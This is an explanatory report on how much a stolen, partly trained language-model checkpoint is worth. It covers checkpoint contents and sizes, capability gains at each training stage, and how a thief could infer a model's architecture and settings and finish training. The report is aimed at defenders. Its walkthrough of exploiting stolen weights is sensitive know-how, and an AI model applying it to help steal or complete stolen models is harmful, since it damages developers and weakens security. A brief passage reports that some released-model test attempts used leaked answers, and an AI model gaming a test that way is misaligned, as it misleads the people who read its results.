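# Theft of unfinished AI models: what training checkpoints are worth and why they are hard to secure

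## What a training run saves to storage

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. During training, they repeatedly save the unfinished model to storage, and each saved state is called a checkpoint.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run and modify the model without the developer's supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, contrasts this with manipulating a model through its prompts, which may cause unsafe behaviour temporarily but never gives the attacker a copy free of all constraints. The agenda adds that an adversary who stole the weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

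Estimates like that one assume a finished model. A thief can take a checkpoint months earlier, but may lack the data and know-how to complete the training. Defenders need to know how much of the finished model's value such a checkpoint holds, because strict protection costs money and slows researchers down, and they have to decide how early in a run to start it. The evidence on general trends is mixed. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, which would make an early checkpoint worth less. It also found that more computing power in initial training still produces better models, and most of that power has gone into a checkpoint by the time initial training ends.

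### How training changes the weights

The leading commercial developers publish little about their training runs. Outsiders can inspect one large run from K2-Horizon, a family of six models that the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in November 2026. *K2-Horizon*, by the institute's K2 Team (2026), documents the training of the largest model, which is called the 375B model and has 379.167 billion weights. It is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only about 24 billion of its weights on any one piece of text, but a file of the model has to contain all of them.

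A language model reads text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. K2-Horizon's larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4. Partway through pretraining, the 375B model's loss was 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the actual next token.

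Training lowers the loss in small steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, 33.6 million tokens in this case, and the software computes a gradient for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called the optimiser then turns the gradients into updates. K2-Horizon used AdamW, a common variant of the optimiser Adam. For every weight w, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the recent gradients g and one of their squares. With K2-Horizon's settings, and leaving out some minor corrections, a step looks like this:

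- m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
- v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²
- w ← w − η · m / √v

The average m smooths out noise between batches. The average v tracks how large this weight's gradient usually is, so that the optimiser can keep a weight with large, erratic gradients from changing too sharply. The two averages make up most of the optimiser state.

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in one step. Developers commonly start it near zero, raise it during a short warm-up, and shrink it towards the end of a stage. This shrinking, called learning-rate decay, lets the weights settle and noticeably lowers the loss. In pretraining the 375B model, the K2 Team instead held the learning rate at its peak to the end, then averaged the weights of four late checkpoints, which has a similar effect. A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore looks somewhat worse than it is, because its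 weights have not yet settled.

### The stages of a run

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, which gives it most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The 375B model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. About 10 trillion tokens of the data were synthetic, meaning that other AI models had generated or rewritten them. Because mistakes at this scale are expensive, the K2 Team first trained small models to settle the main choices, including the data mix (the selection of sources and the proportions between them). They still changed the mix almost halfway through the run, after 7.05 trillion tokens.

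Mid-training continues the same task on more carefully selected text. For K2-Horizon, it used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The K2 Team also increased the length of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens in pretraining to 32,000, then 128,000 and then 512,000. More than half of the mid-training tokens went into the 32,000-token stage, during which the learning rate finally fell to a tenth of its peak. A model that has finished mid-training but had no further training is a base model. In most cases it continues a text competently but does not yet behave like an assistant, although this distinction is less clear for K2-Horizon because it was trained on conversations and agent records early.

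Post-training turns the base model into a product. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in settings such as a search engine or a simulated office. A program scores the results, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team made five copies of the final mid-training checkpoint and trained each in one field: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions while admitting what it doesn't know. Merging the five into one set of weights took a few minutes. The merged model then went through supervised fine-tuning, imitating good examples over a further 330 billion tokens. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

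The last stage, post-training, makes the model useful to customers. It was short in the K2-Horizon run, and everything it built on was already in storage as a checkpoint when it began. Other developers may spend a much larger share of their computing power on post-training, so the proportions are the part of this example least likely to apply to other runs.

### What a checkpoint holds

Developers save checkpoints because long runs break. On a cluster of this size, chips and network links routinely fail, and the loss sometimes rises sharply for no obvious reason. Without a recent checkpoint, developers would lose the run's progress each time. K2-Horizon's software therefore saved one about every 250 steps, or every 8.4 billion tokens.

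A resumable checkpoint contains the weights and everything else the software needs to continue training as if it had never been interrupted. The table lists the usual parts and their sizes for the 375B model, assuming that each of Adam's averages takes 4 bytes per weight, as is common.

| Part | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bytes each | The model itself, at the precision that training needs | 1.52 TB |
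| Average of gradients (m) | Direction of the next updates | 1.52 TB |
| Average of squared gradients (v) | Scale of the next updates | 1.52 TB |
| Weights at 2 bytes each, if the developer stores this copy too | Quick calculation during training and use | 0.76 TB |
| Step counter | Place on the learning-rate schedule | Negligible |
| Position in the data | Which text comes next, so that the run neither repeats nor skips any | Negligible |
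| Random state | Makes the software draw the same random numbers, for instance when it shuffles data | Negligible |

The weights appear at two precisions because training requires more precision than use. A single update may change a weight by a tiny fraction of its value, and at 2 bytes per weight, rounding would erase many updates. The K2 Team therefore kept a master copy at 4 bytes per weight and did most of the arithmetic at 2. A finished model no longer receives updates, so 2 bytes per weight are enough.

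A resumed run can closely repeat what happened before. In one episode, near step 199,555 of the first part of pretraining, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the software went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500, which it did ten times in all. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six went wrong within the next few steps. The run passed the spot without trouble only after the team returned to a much older checkpoint, at step 196,000.

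A weights-only checkpoint contains only the model's weights. It is enough to run the model or begin a new stage of training, but not to continue the old stage exactly. Leaving out the rest seems to lose little. When the K2 Team changed the data mix, they deliberately discarded the optimiser state and started the second part of pretraining from the weights alone, raising the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps, about 0.2% of the run. Adam's running averages help explain why such a restart can work. An average with a factor of 0.9 depends mainly on the last ten or so gradients, and one with a factor of 0.95 on the last twenty or so, so a fresh optimiser gathers what it needs within a few dozen steps. The loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, but the new text differed from the old, so the two figures are not comparable and do not show how much was lost by discarding the state. Still,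 the team was willing to do this in the middle of its most expensive run, which suggests that a thief could manage without the optimiser state, by far the largest part of a full checkpoint.

Research snapshots are models saved from experiments, side branches and small trial runs, and their value varies enormously. When the K2 Team went back to an older checkpoint, they abandoned the steps after it, in one case 4,217 of them. A snapshot saved on such a branch shortly before the trouble began would be nearly as capable as the main model at the same point. At the other extreme, the team tested learning rates on models with only six layers, compared with 61 in the 375B model. Such a small model is nearly worthless as software, but a competitor could learn which settings work from a set of them and their results. Those settings are part of what developers call the recipe, meaning the training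 choices other than the data.

### Sizes and shards

At 2 bytes per weight, 379 billion weights take up 758 GB, which is the size of the file the institute published. The resumable version is six or seven times as large. The 4-byte weights and the two averages together take 12 bytes per weight, or about 4.55 TB. Including the 2-byte copy raises this to 14 bytes per weight, or about 5.3 TB.

The institute also released compressed versions of the finished model, which round each weight to 8 or 4 bits. By the same arithmetic, these are roughly 380 GB and 190 GB, plus some overhead. Rounding can reduce quality somewhat, but the useful content of a 5.3 TB checkpoint may fit into a file less than a twentieth as large. A defender who relies on a checkpoint's size to make theft conspicuous should plan for the smaller file.

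No single chip can hold a model of this size during training. K2-Horizon ran on servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, or about 1.1 TB per server. The 2-byte weights fit into one server, but the 4.55 TB of training state needs more than four, even before counting the gradients and intermediate results. The training software therefore splits the model and its optimiser state into pieces, called shards, and spreads them over the cluster. To save a checkpoint, the machines write their shards in parallel, which is far quicker than collecting everything in one place, so the checkpoint on disk is a folder of many files.

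*Checkpointing and Fine-Tuning a Model with Model Parallelism*, Amazon Web Services' manual for one of its training libraries, describes a typical arrangement. A "partial" checkpoint can be used to resume training, and contains each machine's piece, or shard, of the model, the matching optimiser state, and any extra data the developer adds. A "full" checkpoint contains less, despite its name. It joins the model shards into one file for running the model or starting new training, and omits the optimiser state. Sharding is done for convenience and offers little security. A few shards are only fragments of a model, but anyone who has all the weight shards can turn them into a working copy with a routine conversion.

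### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. The intruders reached some customers' "incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

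The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that they are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The record contains no account of a thief who took an unfinished frontier model and tried to complete it. Evidence on how that would go has to come from people who did something similar lawfully, with checkpoints that developers chose to publish. Many are now available. For K2-Horizon alone, the institute released 380, including 68 of the 375B model that cover every stage of its training.

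## What a model can do at each stage of training

### What the loss predicts

Loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more text, so developers can estimate the result of a run before they pay for it. The same regularity gives a rough value for a checkpoint taken partway. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the best-known formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

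L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of a run, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The other symbols are constants, which researchers set so that the formula matches past runs as closely as possible. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's team had ended the search for the best constants too early. They repeated it with 240 data points reconstructed from one of the original charts, and arrived at these values:

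- E = 1.8172 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. Nobody can predict every next word with certainty, so this part never goes away.
- A/N^α, with A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478, is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β, with B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.

One of the smaller K2-Horizon models has 32 billion weights and was trained on 22 trillion tokens. For a run of that size, the formula gives the following losses halfway through training and at the end.

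| Part of the loss | 11 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| B/D^β | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Total | 1.960 | 1.952 |

Stopping at half the tokens raises the loss by only about 0.008, or 0.4%. It also saves half the computing power, because the work of training grows roughly in proportion to N times D. (K2-Horizon's own losses are not comparable with these figures, since loss depends on the text and on how the software cuts it into tokens.)

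The second half of training achieves so little because of the exponent β. Doubling the tokens divides the last term by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29, which removes only 22% of it. After 11 trillion tokens the term is just 0.035, so another doubling would lower it by only 0.008. To get that reduction for this particular model, a thief would have to train it on another 11 trillion tokens, which takes as much computing power as the developer had spent up to the theft.

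The gap is so small partly because the run is very long for the model's size. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, training on around 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power, and this run uses almost 700. Many developers accept that inefficiency because a smaller model is cheaper to operate afterwards. If the run were 640 billion tokens long, or 20 per weight, stopping halfway would raise the loss by about 0.029. The halfway checkpoint is therefore closest to the finished model when a developer trains a fairly small model for a very long time.

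Even an average improvement of 0.008 per token is worth something, because it adds up. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the fully trained model would typically assign the actual text a probability roughly 3,000 times as high as the checkpoint would. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so the improvement may come mainly from the few that depend on a rare fact or a difficult step in an argument.

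However, the example applies the formula far outside the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann's runs went up to about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, so 22 trillion tokens is about 44 times the most used in any run. With Hoffmann's original constants, the rise would be about 0.014 instead of 0.008. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, found that the errors of the one used here were roughly three to seven times as large far outside the range of the fitted runs as inside it. The figure of 0.008 is good enough to show that returns diminish steeply, but not to price a real checkpoint.

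### Why a mid-run checkpoint scores below its worth

The formula also underestimates the loss of a checkpoint stolen in the middle of a run. Hoffmann's team recorded the loss at the end of each run, after the learning rate had fallen, so the figure for 11 trillion tokens describes a run that was meant to end there. In a longer run, the learning rate would not have finished falling by that point.

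Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, using several forms of decay and, for comparison, a constant learning rate. Without decay, the final loss was 0.071 higher for the smaller model and 0.127 higher for the larger one than with the best form of decay. These increases are about 9 and 16 times the 0.008 from the worked example. The comparison is crude because the models and the text were different, but leaving out the decay seems to raise the measured loss far more than leaving out half of the tokens.

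Most of that extra loss is superficial, because it comes from unsettled weights that keep overshooting the lowest point nearby, first in one direction and then in another. Smaller steps remove it quickly, and averaging several checkpoints cancels much of it. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a model with 16.3 billion weights. The average of undecayed checkpoints scored 63.95 points, slightly higher than the 62.67 of a model with a real decay, so the undecayed checkpoints evidently had the ability already.

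Yano and colleagues also tested how such models respond to further training. Before fine-tuning, the undecayed models scored 1.7 points (1 billion weights) and 0.8 points (8 billion) below the best decayed ones on standard tests. After the same supervised fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The researchers attribute this to the undecayed weights lying in a flatter region, where moving them changes the loss less, so fine-tuning can add new behaviour with less damage to the model's existing knowledge.

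The differences after fine-tuning were small, and the largest model in the experiment had only 8 billion weights. The effect on mid-training was larger. When the 8-billion-weight models all went through mid-training with decay, those pretrained without decay scored 5.6 to 10.1 points higher on standard tests than the others. This may be partly because the others entered mid-training with a learning rate only a tenth as high, and so had less opportunity to learn from it.

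A defender who tests a checkpoint mid-run should therefore treat the score as a minimum, especially when pretraining includes no decay, as with K2-Horizon's 375B model.

A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative for no obvious reason. *K2-Horizon* reports that 20,000 steps into mid-training, the 3.7B model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points and its score on school mathematics by about 15. The training loss looked normal, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. A thief who took only one checkpoint might get a bad one like this, but could reduce that risk by taking several and using the best.

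### Knowledge comes before skill

Few developers publish test scores from the middle of pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026) includes some for Olmo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, on a test of writing step-by-step instructions for practical tasks. The version with 7 billion weights scored as follows.

| Olmo 2 7B checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% of pretraining steps | 4.74 |
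| 20% | 7.10 |
| 40% | 7.66 |
| 60% | 8.39 |
| 80% | 8.84 |
| End of pretraining | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 27.36 |

During pretraining, the scores rose much as the formula would suggest. The model reached two-thirds of its end-of-pretraining score in the first fifth of the steps, then improved slowly. Mid-training broke this pattern by more than doubling the score with about 150 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 4 trillion used in pretraining. Someone who stole the checkpoint at 40% would have had a model that scored nearly three-quarters as high as the one at the end of pretraining, but only 28% as high as the finished model.

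Model size also matters. An early checkpoint of a very large model can be better than a small model that has finished pretraining. The Olmo 2 version with 32 billion weights scored 1.79 after only 7,000 steps, while the version with 1 billion weights scored 1.59 at the end of its pretraining.

Mid-training improves some abilities more than others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the same tests on checkpoints from several open model families. The table compares scores after pretraining with scores after the rest of base-model training, which includes mid-training and any extra training on long documents. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects, and the other two columns are averages over several tests.

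| Model | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 48.4 → 61.4 | 29.8 → 39.7 | 71.7 → 76.2 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 33.2 → 53.9 | 16.0 → 20.5 | 72.3 → 75.0 |
| Marin 32B | 25.8 → 49.3 | 13.9 → 30.8 | 69.5 → 75.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 34.2 → 40.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 67.3 → 69.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | 46.1 → 72.8 | 35.4 → 38.3 | 75.2 → 75.6 |

At the end of pretraining, all five models already had at least 92% of their later MMLU scores, but between 52% and 84% of their later mathematics scores. Learning-rate decay accounts for some of the late gains, since Marin's pretraining checkpoint came before any decay. Decay can't be the main reason for Olmo 3's gains, because that model's learning rate had already fallen to about a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Those gains probably came mostly from the new mid-training data, which was rich in mathematics problems, code and written-out reasoning.

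A later checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one at some tasks. Olmo 3 32B scored 69.7 in mathematics after mid-training, then lost eight points when the developers trained it on long documents. Someone interested only in mathematics would do better with the earlier checkpoint.

K2-Horizon's 375B model shows the same division at a larger scale. Between the first and the last of its four mid-training stages, its MMLU score rose only from 89.1 to 89.5. Its score rose from 81.3 to 92.5 on AIME 2026, a difficult competition for secondary-school students, and from 70.7 to 84.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The K2 Team tested its pretraining checkpoints under different conditions, so there are no comparable figures from before mid-training.

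The score of 81.3 on AIME after just one stage of mid-training is much higher than one would expect from the older models. The pretraining data probably explains this. *K2-Horizon* reports that nearly 17% of the pretraining corpus consisted of worked solutions with explicit reasoning, which other developers have often kept for later. The order in which abilities appear therefore depends a good deal on when the developer introduces the relevant text. Defenders know their own data schedule, so they can expect a checkpoint to become more valuable soon after they add a new kind of data.

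### When a model learns to carry out tasks

Much of the commercial value of recent models comes from their use as agents, which work through a task in many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Developers usually test a model's ability to do this only after post-training, because the software that runs agents requires a model to follow instructions in a fixed format, which base models often fail to do.

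Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got around the problem by presenting each task as a half-written log of someone's work and letting the base model continue it. Another model had supplied the first three steps. Software carried out each command the base model wrote and added the result to the log. If the base model repeated itself or tried to finish without changing anything, it got one short hint.

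The researchers applied this to nine checkpoints from Tencent's training run of a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. The test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software. After general pretraining and a decay stage with better data, the model repaired 10.15% of them. The next stage added records of agents at work and longer texts, and the score rose to 27.30%. Two further stages with still longer texts raised it to 30.65%.

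During the decay stage, the model mostly learned to write its turns and commands in the correct form. The share of its turns that the software could read rose from 89% to 99%, and the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%. But only 36% of its attempts produced a repair that the software could apply, whether or not the repair fixed the fault. That share rose to 64% in the following stage, when the model also edited files and tested its changes more often. That stage introduced longer texts and agent records together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The checkpoint from the decay stage had never trained on texts as long as some of these logs.

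Much of this improvement would not have shown up on standard tests. In the last third of general pretraining, the model's average on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code rose by 0.25 points, while its score on software repair rose by 2.23. In the last third of the stage with agent records, the gains were 0.09 and 4.35 points. A developer who watched only the standard tests might conclude that the model had stopped improving while its checkpoints were still becoming more useful to a thief.

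Mid-training also prepares a model for reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning method strongly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. It worked on the Qwen models because they had seen plenty of worked reasoning in mid-training and already corrected some of their own mistakes, which gave them behavior that reinforcement learning could strengthen. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining may therefore be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, even if it has nearly all the knowledge of the finished model.

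### What arrives in post-training

Some base models are already fairly capable agents. Qin and colleagues also tested MiMo-V2.5, a Xiaomi model whose weights anyone can download. The base version repaired 37.7% of the software faults on a single attempt, and the post-trained version repaired 74.0%. For Qwen3.5-35B, from another Chinese developer, the figures were 34.2% and 49.4%. The two versions of each model ran in different software, so the differences are only approximate.

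The base models fell short in large part because they were unreliable. Given eight attempts at each of the 500 faults, the MiMo base model repaired 59.4% at least once but only 16.4% every time. It submitted no changes in 35% of attempts, compared with 1.6% after post-training. When one of its changes failed a test, it made another valid edit 28% of the time, compared with 57% after post-training. A thief could partly compensate by running the model many times and keeping the results that pass an automatic check, such as a program's tests. This is much harder for tasks without a clear right answer.

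*K2-Horizon* again gives the most detailed record of post-training in a large model. The table shows the 375B model from the end of mid-training, through reinforcement learning and the merging of its five specialised copies, to its release after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |
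| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 59.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service for a bank) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23.5 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 15.1 | 34.9 | 74.7 |

The last two rows come from the same set of factual questions. The model had no more factual knowledge at the end than at the beginning, but it had become far better at declining questions it could not answer correctly. The base model had nearly the same knowledge but mixed it with many confident mistakes, so it would have been much less valuable to a user who could not check its answers.

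The rise on Terminal-Bench is harder to interpret. The K2 Team found that many of the model's early failures came from bad habits. At the end of mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained a loop in which the model sent commands to interrupt or exit a program for five or more turns in a row. Reinforcement learning barely lowered this, to 11.6%. The loops almost disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, which used examples from the same agent software as the test. In those examples, the agent usually waited when a program was slow to respond. The comparable part of the last mid-training stage contained 446 such moments, and the agent did not wait in any of them.

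The model also had trouble with the format of its replies. The software rejected 1.49 unreadable replies per attempt after mid-training, 3.26 after reinforcement learning and 0.11 in the released model. A good part of the final jump from 46.1% to 70.2% may therefore reflect familiarity with one piece of software, and a thief who used the earlier checkpoint in a more familiar setting might lose less than the difference in scores implies. The released model's score is also slightly inflated. The team had another model review the 500 successful attempts, and it flagged 24 for using leaked answers or similar shortcuts. Without those, the pass rate would be 66.9%.

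An Olmo 3 checkpoint taken after the first step of post-training was already close to the final model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The base model, with 32 billion weights, scored 43.8. After that first step, supervised fine-tuning on long written-out solutions, the model scored 95.6, and the remaining stages added less than a point. The base model was tested under different conditions, because only the later versions could reason at length before answering. On the harder AIME 2025, the later stages added more, raising the score from 66.2 after fine-tuning to 78.1 at the end.

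The ability to follow precise instructions came later still. On IFBench, which tests whether a model respects specific constraints on its answer, Olmo 3 scored 37.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 68.1 after an initial period of reinforcement learning and a long extension of it. Its score on a group of safety tests rose from 64.8 to 83.6 over the same stages. A thief who takes an earlier checkpoint also misses some of that safety training, but is unlikely to want it.

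### What a thief gets at each moment

The table below combines these results. The boundaries between rows are approximate, and if a developer introduces reasoning or agent records earlier, the model gains the corresponding abilities earlier.

| Moment of theft | What works at once | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth of pretraining | Fluent text and scattered knowledge. Olmo 2 7B had under half of its end-of-pretraining score for writing instructions. | Most skill in mathematics, code and practical tasks, and nearly all of the training |
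| Halfway through pretraining | Continuing a text competently, with broad knowledge. Olmo 2 7B had about three-quarters of its end-of-pretraining score. | The other half of the tokens, which lowers the loss only slightly; learning-rate decay; all later stages |
| End of pretraining | Nearly all of the finished base model's general knowledge, at least 92% of the MMLU score in five open families | Learning-rate decay, in runs that postpone it; much of the skill in mathematics and code; long documents; most agent skills |
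| End of mid-training | Strong mathematics, science and code, and some work as an agent. K2-Horizon 375B passed 37.8% of its command-line tasks. | Reliability over many steps, declining to answer when unsure, precise instruction-following |
| Partway through post-training | Most abilities in the fields trained so far. K2-Horizon 375B passed 46.1% after reinforcement learning. | Fields and software formats that the remaining stages would have covered |
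| Finished model | Everything the weights can do. K2-Horizon 375B passed 70.2%. | Nothing in the weights; only the developer's surrounding software and services |

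## Finishing a stolen run without the developer's recipe

A model stolen partway through its run has not gone through learning-rate decay or any of the later stages of training. To complete them, a thief has to get the model working in suitable software, restart the training and finish it properly. The developer has learned how to do each of these things, often through expensive experiments, but a checkpoint contains only part of that knowledge.

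### Working out the architecture

A weight file is a collection of named tables of numbers, called tensors. A tensor's name normally indicates its layer and function, and the tensors' dimensions reveal most of the architecture. K2-Horizon's 375B model represents each token internally as a list of 6,144 numbers. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 193 small networks called experts, and each expert consists of three tensors of 6,144 by 1,792. Together, the experts hold about 369.7 billion of the model's 379.167 billion weights. Someone who had only the file could therefore work out the model's depth, width, vocabulary size and number of experts.

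Some design choices don't affect the dimensions of any tensor. *K2-Horizon* describes several:

- The 375B model sends each token through eight of the 192 specialised experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses. Counting the tensors gives 193 experts, but not the number that should work on a token.
- Models regularly rescale their internal representations by dividing them by their typical size. The 32B model does this separately for four groups of 1,280 numbers, and the 375B model does it for all 6,144 at once. The number of groups has no effect on the size of the file.
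- The 36B model multiplies the output of its attention layers by a "gate", which it computes with a function called softplus. Sigmoid is a more common choice. For an input of zero, sigmoid gives 0.5 and the K2 Team's version of softplus gives 1, so the wrong function could halve the signal.
- All the models encode the position of a token as a rotation, whose speed depends on a constant called the RoPE base. The K2 Team set it to 500,000 in pretraining and raised it to 1 million and then 10 million as the texts became longer.

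Developers usually keep such settings in a small configuration file near the weights, so a thief may not have to guess them. Without that file, trial and error would probably be enough, because most settings have only a few plausible values and a wrong one makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which is easy to measure. The search would take longer if a model had several unusual features, since an error in one could hide that another was right. But much of the design is often already public. For example, the K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, an open-weight family.

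The tokenizer, which assigns a number to each piece of text, would be much harder to replace. The weight file has a row of numbers for each of the 250,624 vocabulary entries but doesn't show which text each row represents, and there are too many possible assignments to try them all. However, every machine that tests or runs the model needs the tokenizer, so it is probably one of the easier files to find.

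An unfamiliar number format is a smaller obstacle. In some formats a group of weights shares a scale factor, so a thief who didn't know the layout would get meaningless values. But after decoding the weights, the thief doesn't need to keep the developer's format. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the software company Cursor used an 8-bit format called MXFP8 when it continued training Kimi K2.5, another company's model.

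The thief's software also has to recognise the tensors by name. AWS's training library translates the names automatically for the architectures it supports, and users can supply a translation function for others. Most such conversions only rename and rearrange the weights. Rescaling the weights is riskier, even if the model's outputs stay the same. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested such a change and then continued training with a fresh optimiser. The perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) ended up about 0.28 higher than in a control run without the change.

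### Working out the settings

A resumable checkpoint contains more of the recipe than the weights alone do. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the files that a common training setup writes. The optimiser file groups the weights and records each group's learning rate and weight decay. (Weight decay shrinks weights slightly at every step, and AdamW applies it to most of them.) Other files record the current step, the current learning rate and the options the developer chose for the run.

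A thief who had several weights-only checkpoints could still work out how the learning rate had changed during training. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, compared successive checkpoints of a model with 2.4 billion weights. The largest change in any weight closely followed the learning rate, as expected with Adam, which multiplies every update by that rate. The changes would therefore show when decay began. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) had the more ambitious aim of learning how weights encode the properties of a training setup in general. That requires many networks to compare, and a thief could hardly assemble that many at frontier scale.

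The table shows where a thief might find the main settings of a run like K2-Horizon's.

| Setting | Where to find it | Value for the 375B model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, width, vocabulary | Dimensions of the tensors | 61; 6,144; 250,624 |
| Experts per token | Configuration file, or trial and error | 8 of 192, plus 1 shared |
| RoPE base | Configuration file, or trial and error | 500,000 |
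| Peak learning rate | Optimiser file or saved options | 0.00014 |
| Weight decay | Optimiser file | 0.073 |
| Batch size | Saved options | 33.6 million tokens |
| Later stages | Usually outside the checkpoint | Four mid-training stages of 1.09, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.20 trillion tokens, then post-training |

The plan for the later training stages is the most likely to be missing, because the software does not need it until those stages begin. A thief can instead use a plan published for another model. *K2-Horizon*, for example, gives the length, batch size, learning rate, warm-up and RoPE base of every mid-training stage for six model sizes. Such a plan may fit the stolen model less well than the developer's own, but it has already worked on a large model.

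### What research snapshots add

A thief who took a developer's small trial models and their results could skip some of the work of finding good settings.

One of the most important settings is the learning rate. Training is slow if it is too low and unstable if it is too high. The K2 Team tried a range of values on small models and found that the best one fell roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's size:

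η ≈ c / √N

Here N is the number of weights the model uses per token, leaving out the vocabulary tables, and c is a constant. The 3.7B model has an N of 3.775 billion and trained with a learning rate of 0.0004. The 375B model has an N of 23.59 billion, so the rule predicts a learning rate of 0.00016, and the team used 0.00014. A few small runs would have brought a rival close to the right learning rate for a much larger model.

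This rule does not hold for every developer. Hu and colleagues used a method called Tensor Programs to adjust parts of their models according to size, and their best base learning rate then stayed near 0.01 from 40 million to 2.1 billion weights. A rival who knew only the published literature would have to find out which rule fits a given architecture, but one who had a set of snapshots from that architecture could tell from those.

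Other experiments save a rival from a plausible mistake. The K2 Team first planned to use 67 million tokens per step, close to the published figure for DeepSeek-V3, a well-known Chinese model. They compared a scaled-down version of this batch size with one about half as large, using models of three widths and nine learning rates, for a total of 54 combinations. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, but results on text outside the training data ranged from 1.1% better to 0.1% worse. The team chose to halve the batch. A thief who found only the finished model's settings would learn the batch size but not how narrow the evidence for it was.

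The weights of a small model do not show why someone trained it. A thief would have to test the models to see which did best, and would need their configuration files or logs to find out how they differed. Even then, the best small run may be a poor guide to training a larger model. When the K2 Team compared three data mixes, the one that did best in models with 1.5 billion weights was the one they predicted would do worst at 32 billion. The developer's calculations behind such predictions may therefore be worth more than the snapshots.

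Research snapshots are useful but not essential for finishing the stolen model, because the main run's own files usually contain its settings. The snapshots would be worth more to a rival who wanted to train a new model of a different size.

### Restarting with an empty optimiser

A thief who has only the weights must start with an empty optimiser, and the loss can jump as a result. Adam's running averages, m and v, begin at zero and are too small during the first steps. The full update rule corrects for this. With K2-Horizon's settings, and leaving out weight decay, it is:

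- m̂ = m / (1 − 0.9^t)
- v̂ = v / (1 − 0.95^t)
- w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here t counts the steps since the optimiser started, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After the first step, m is 0.1 g and v is 0.05 g², where g is the gradient. The corrections turn these into g and g², so the fraction is g/|g|, which is 1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient was very small or mostly noise.

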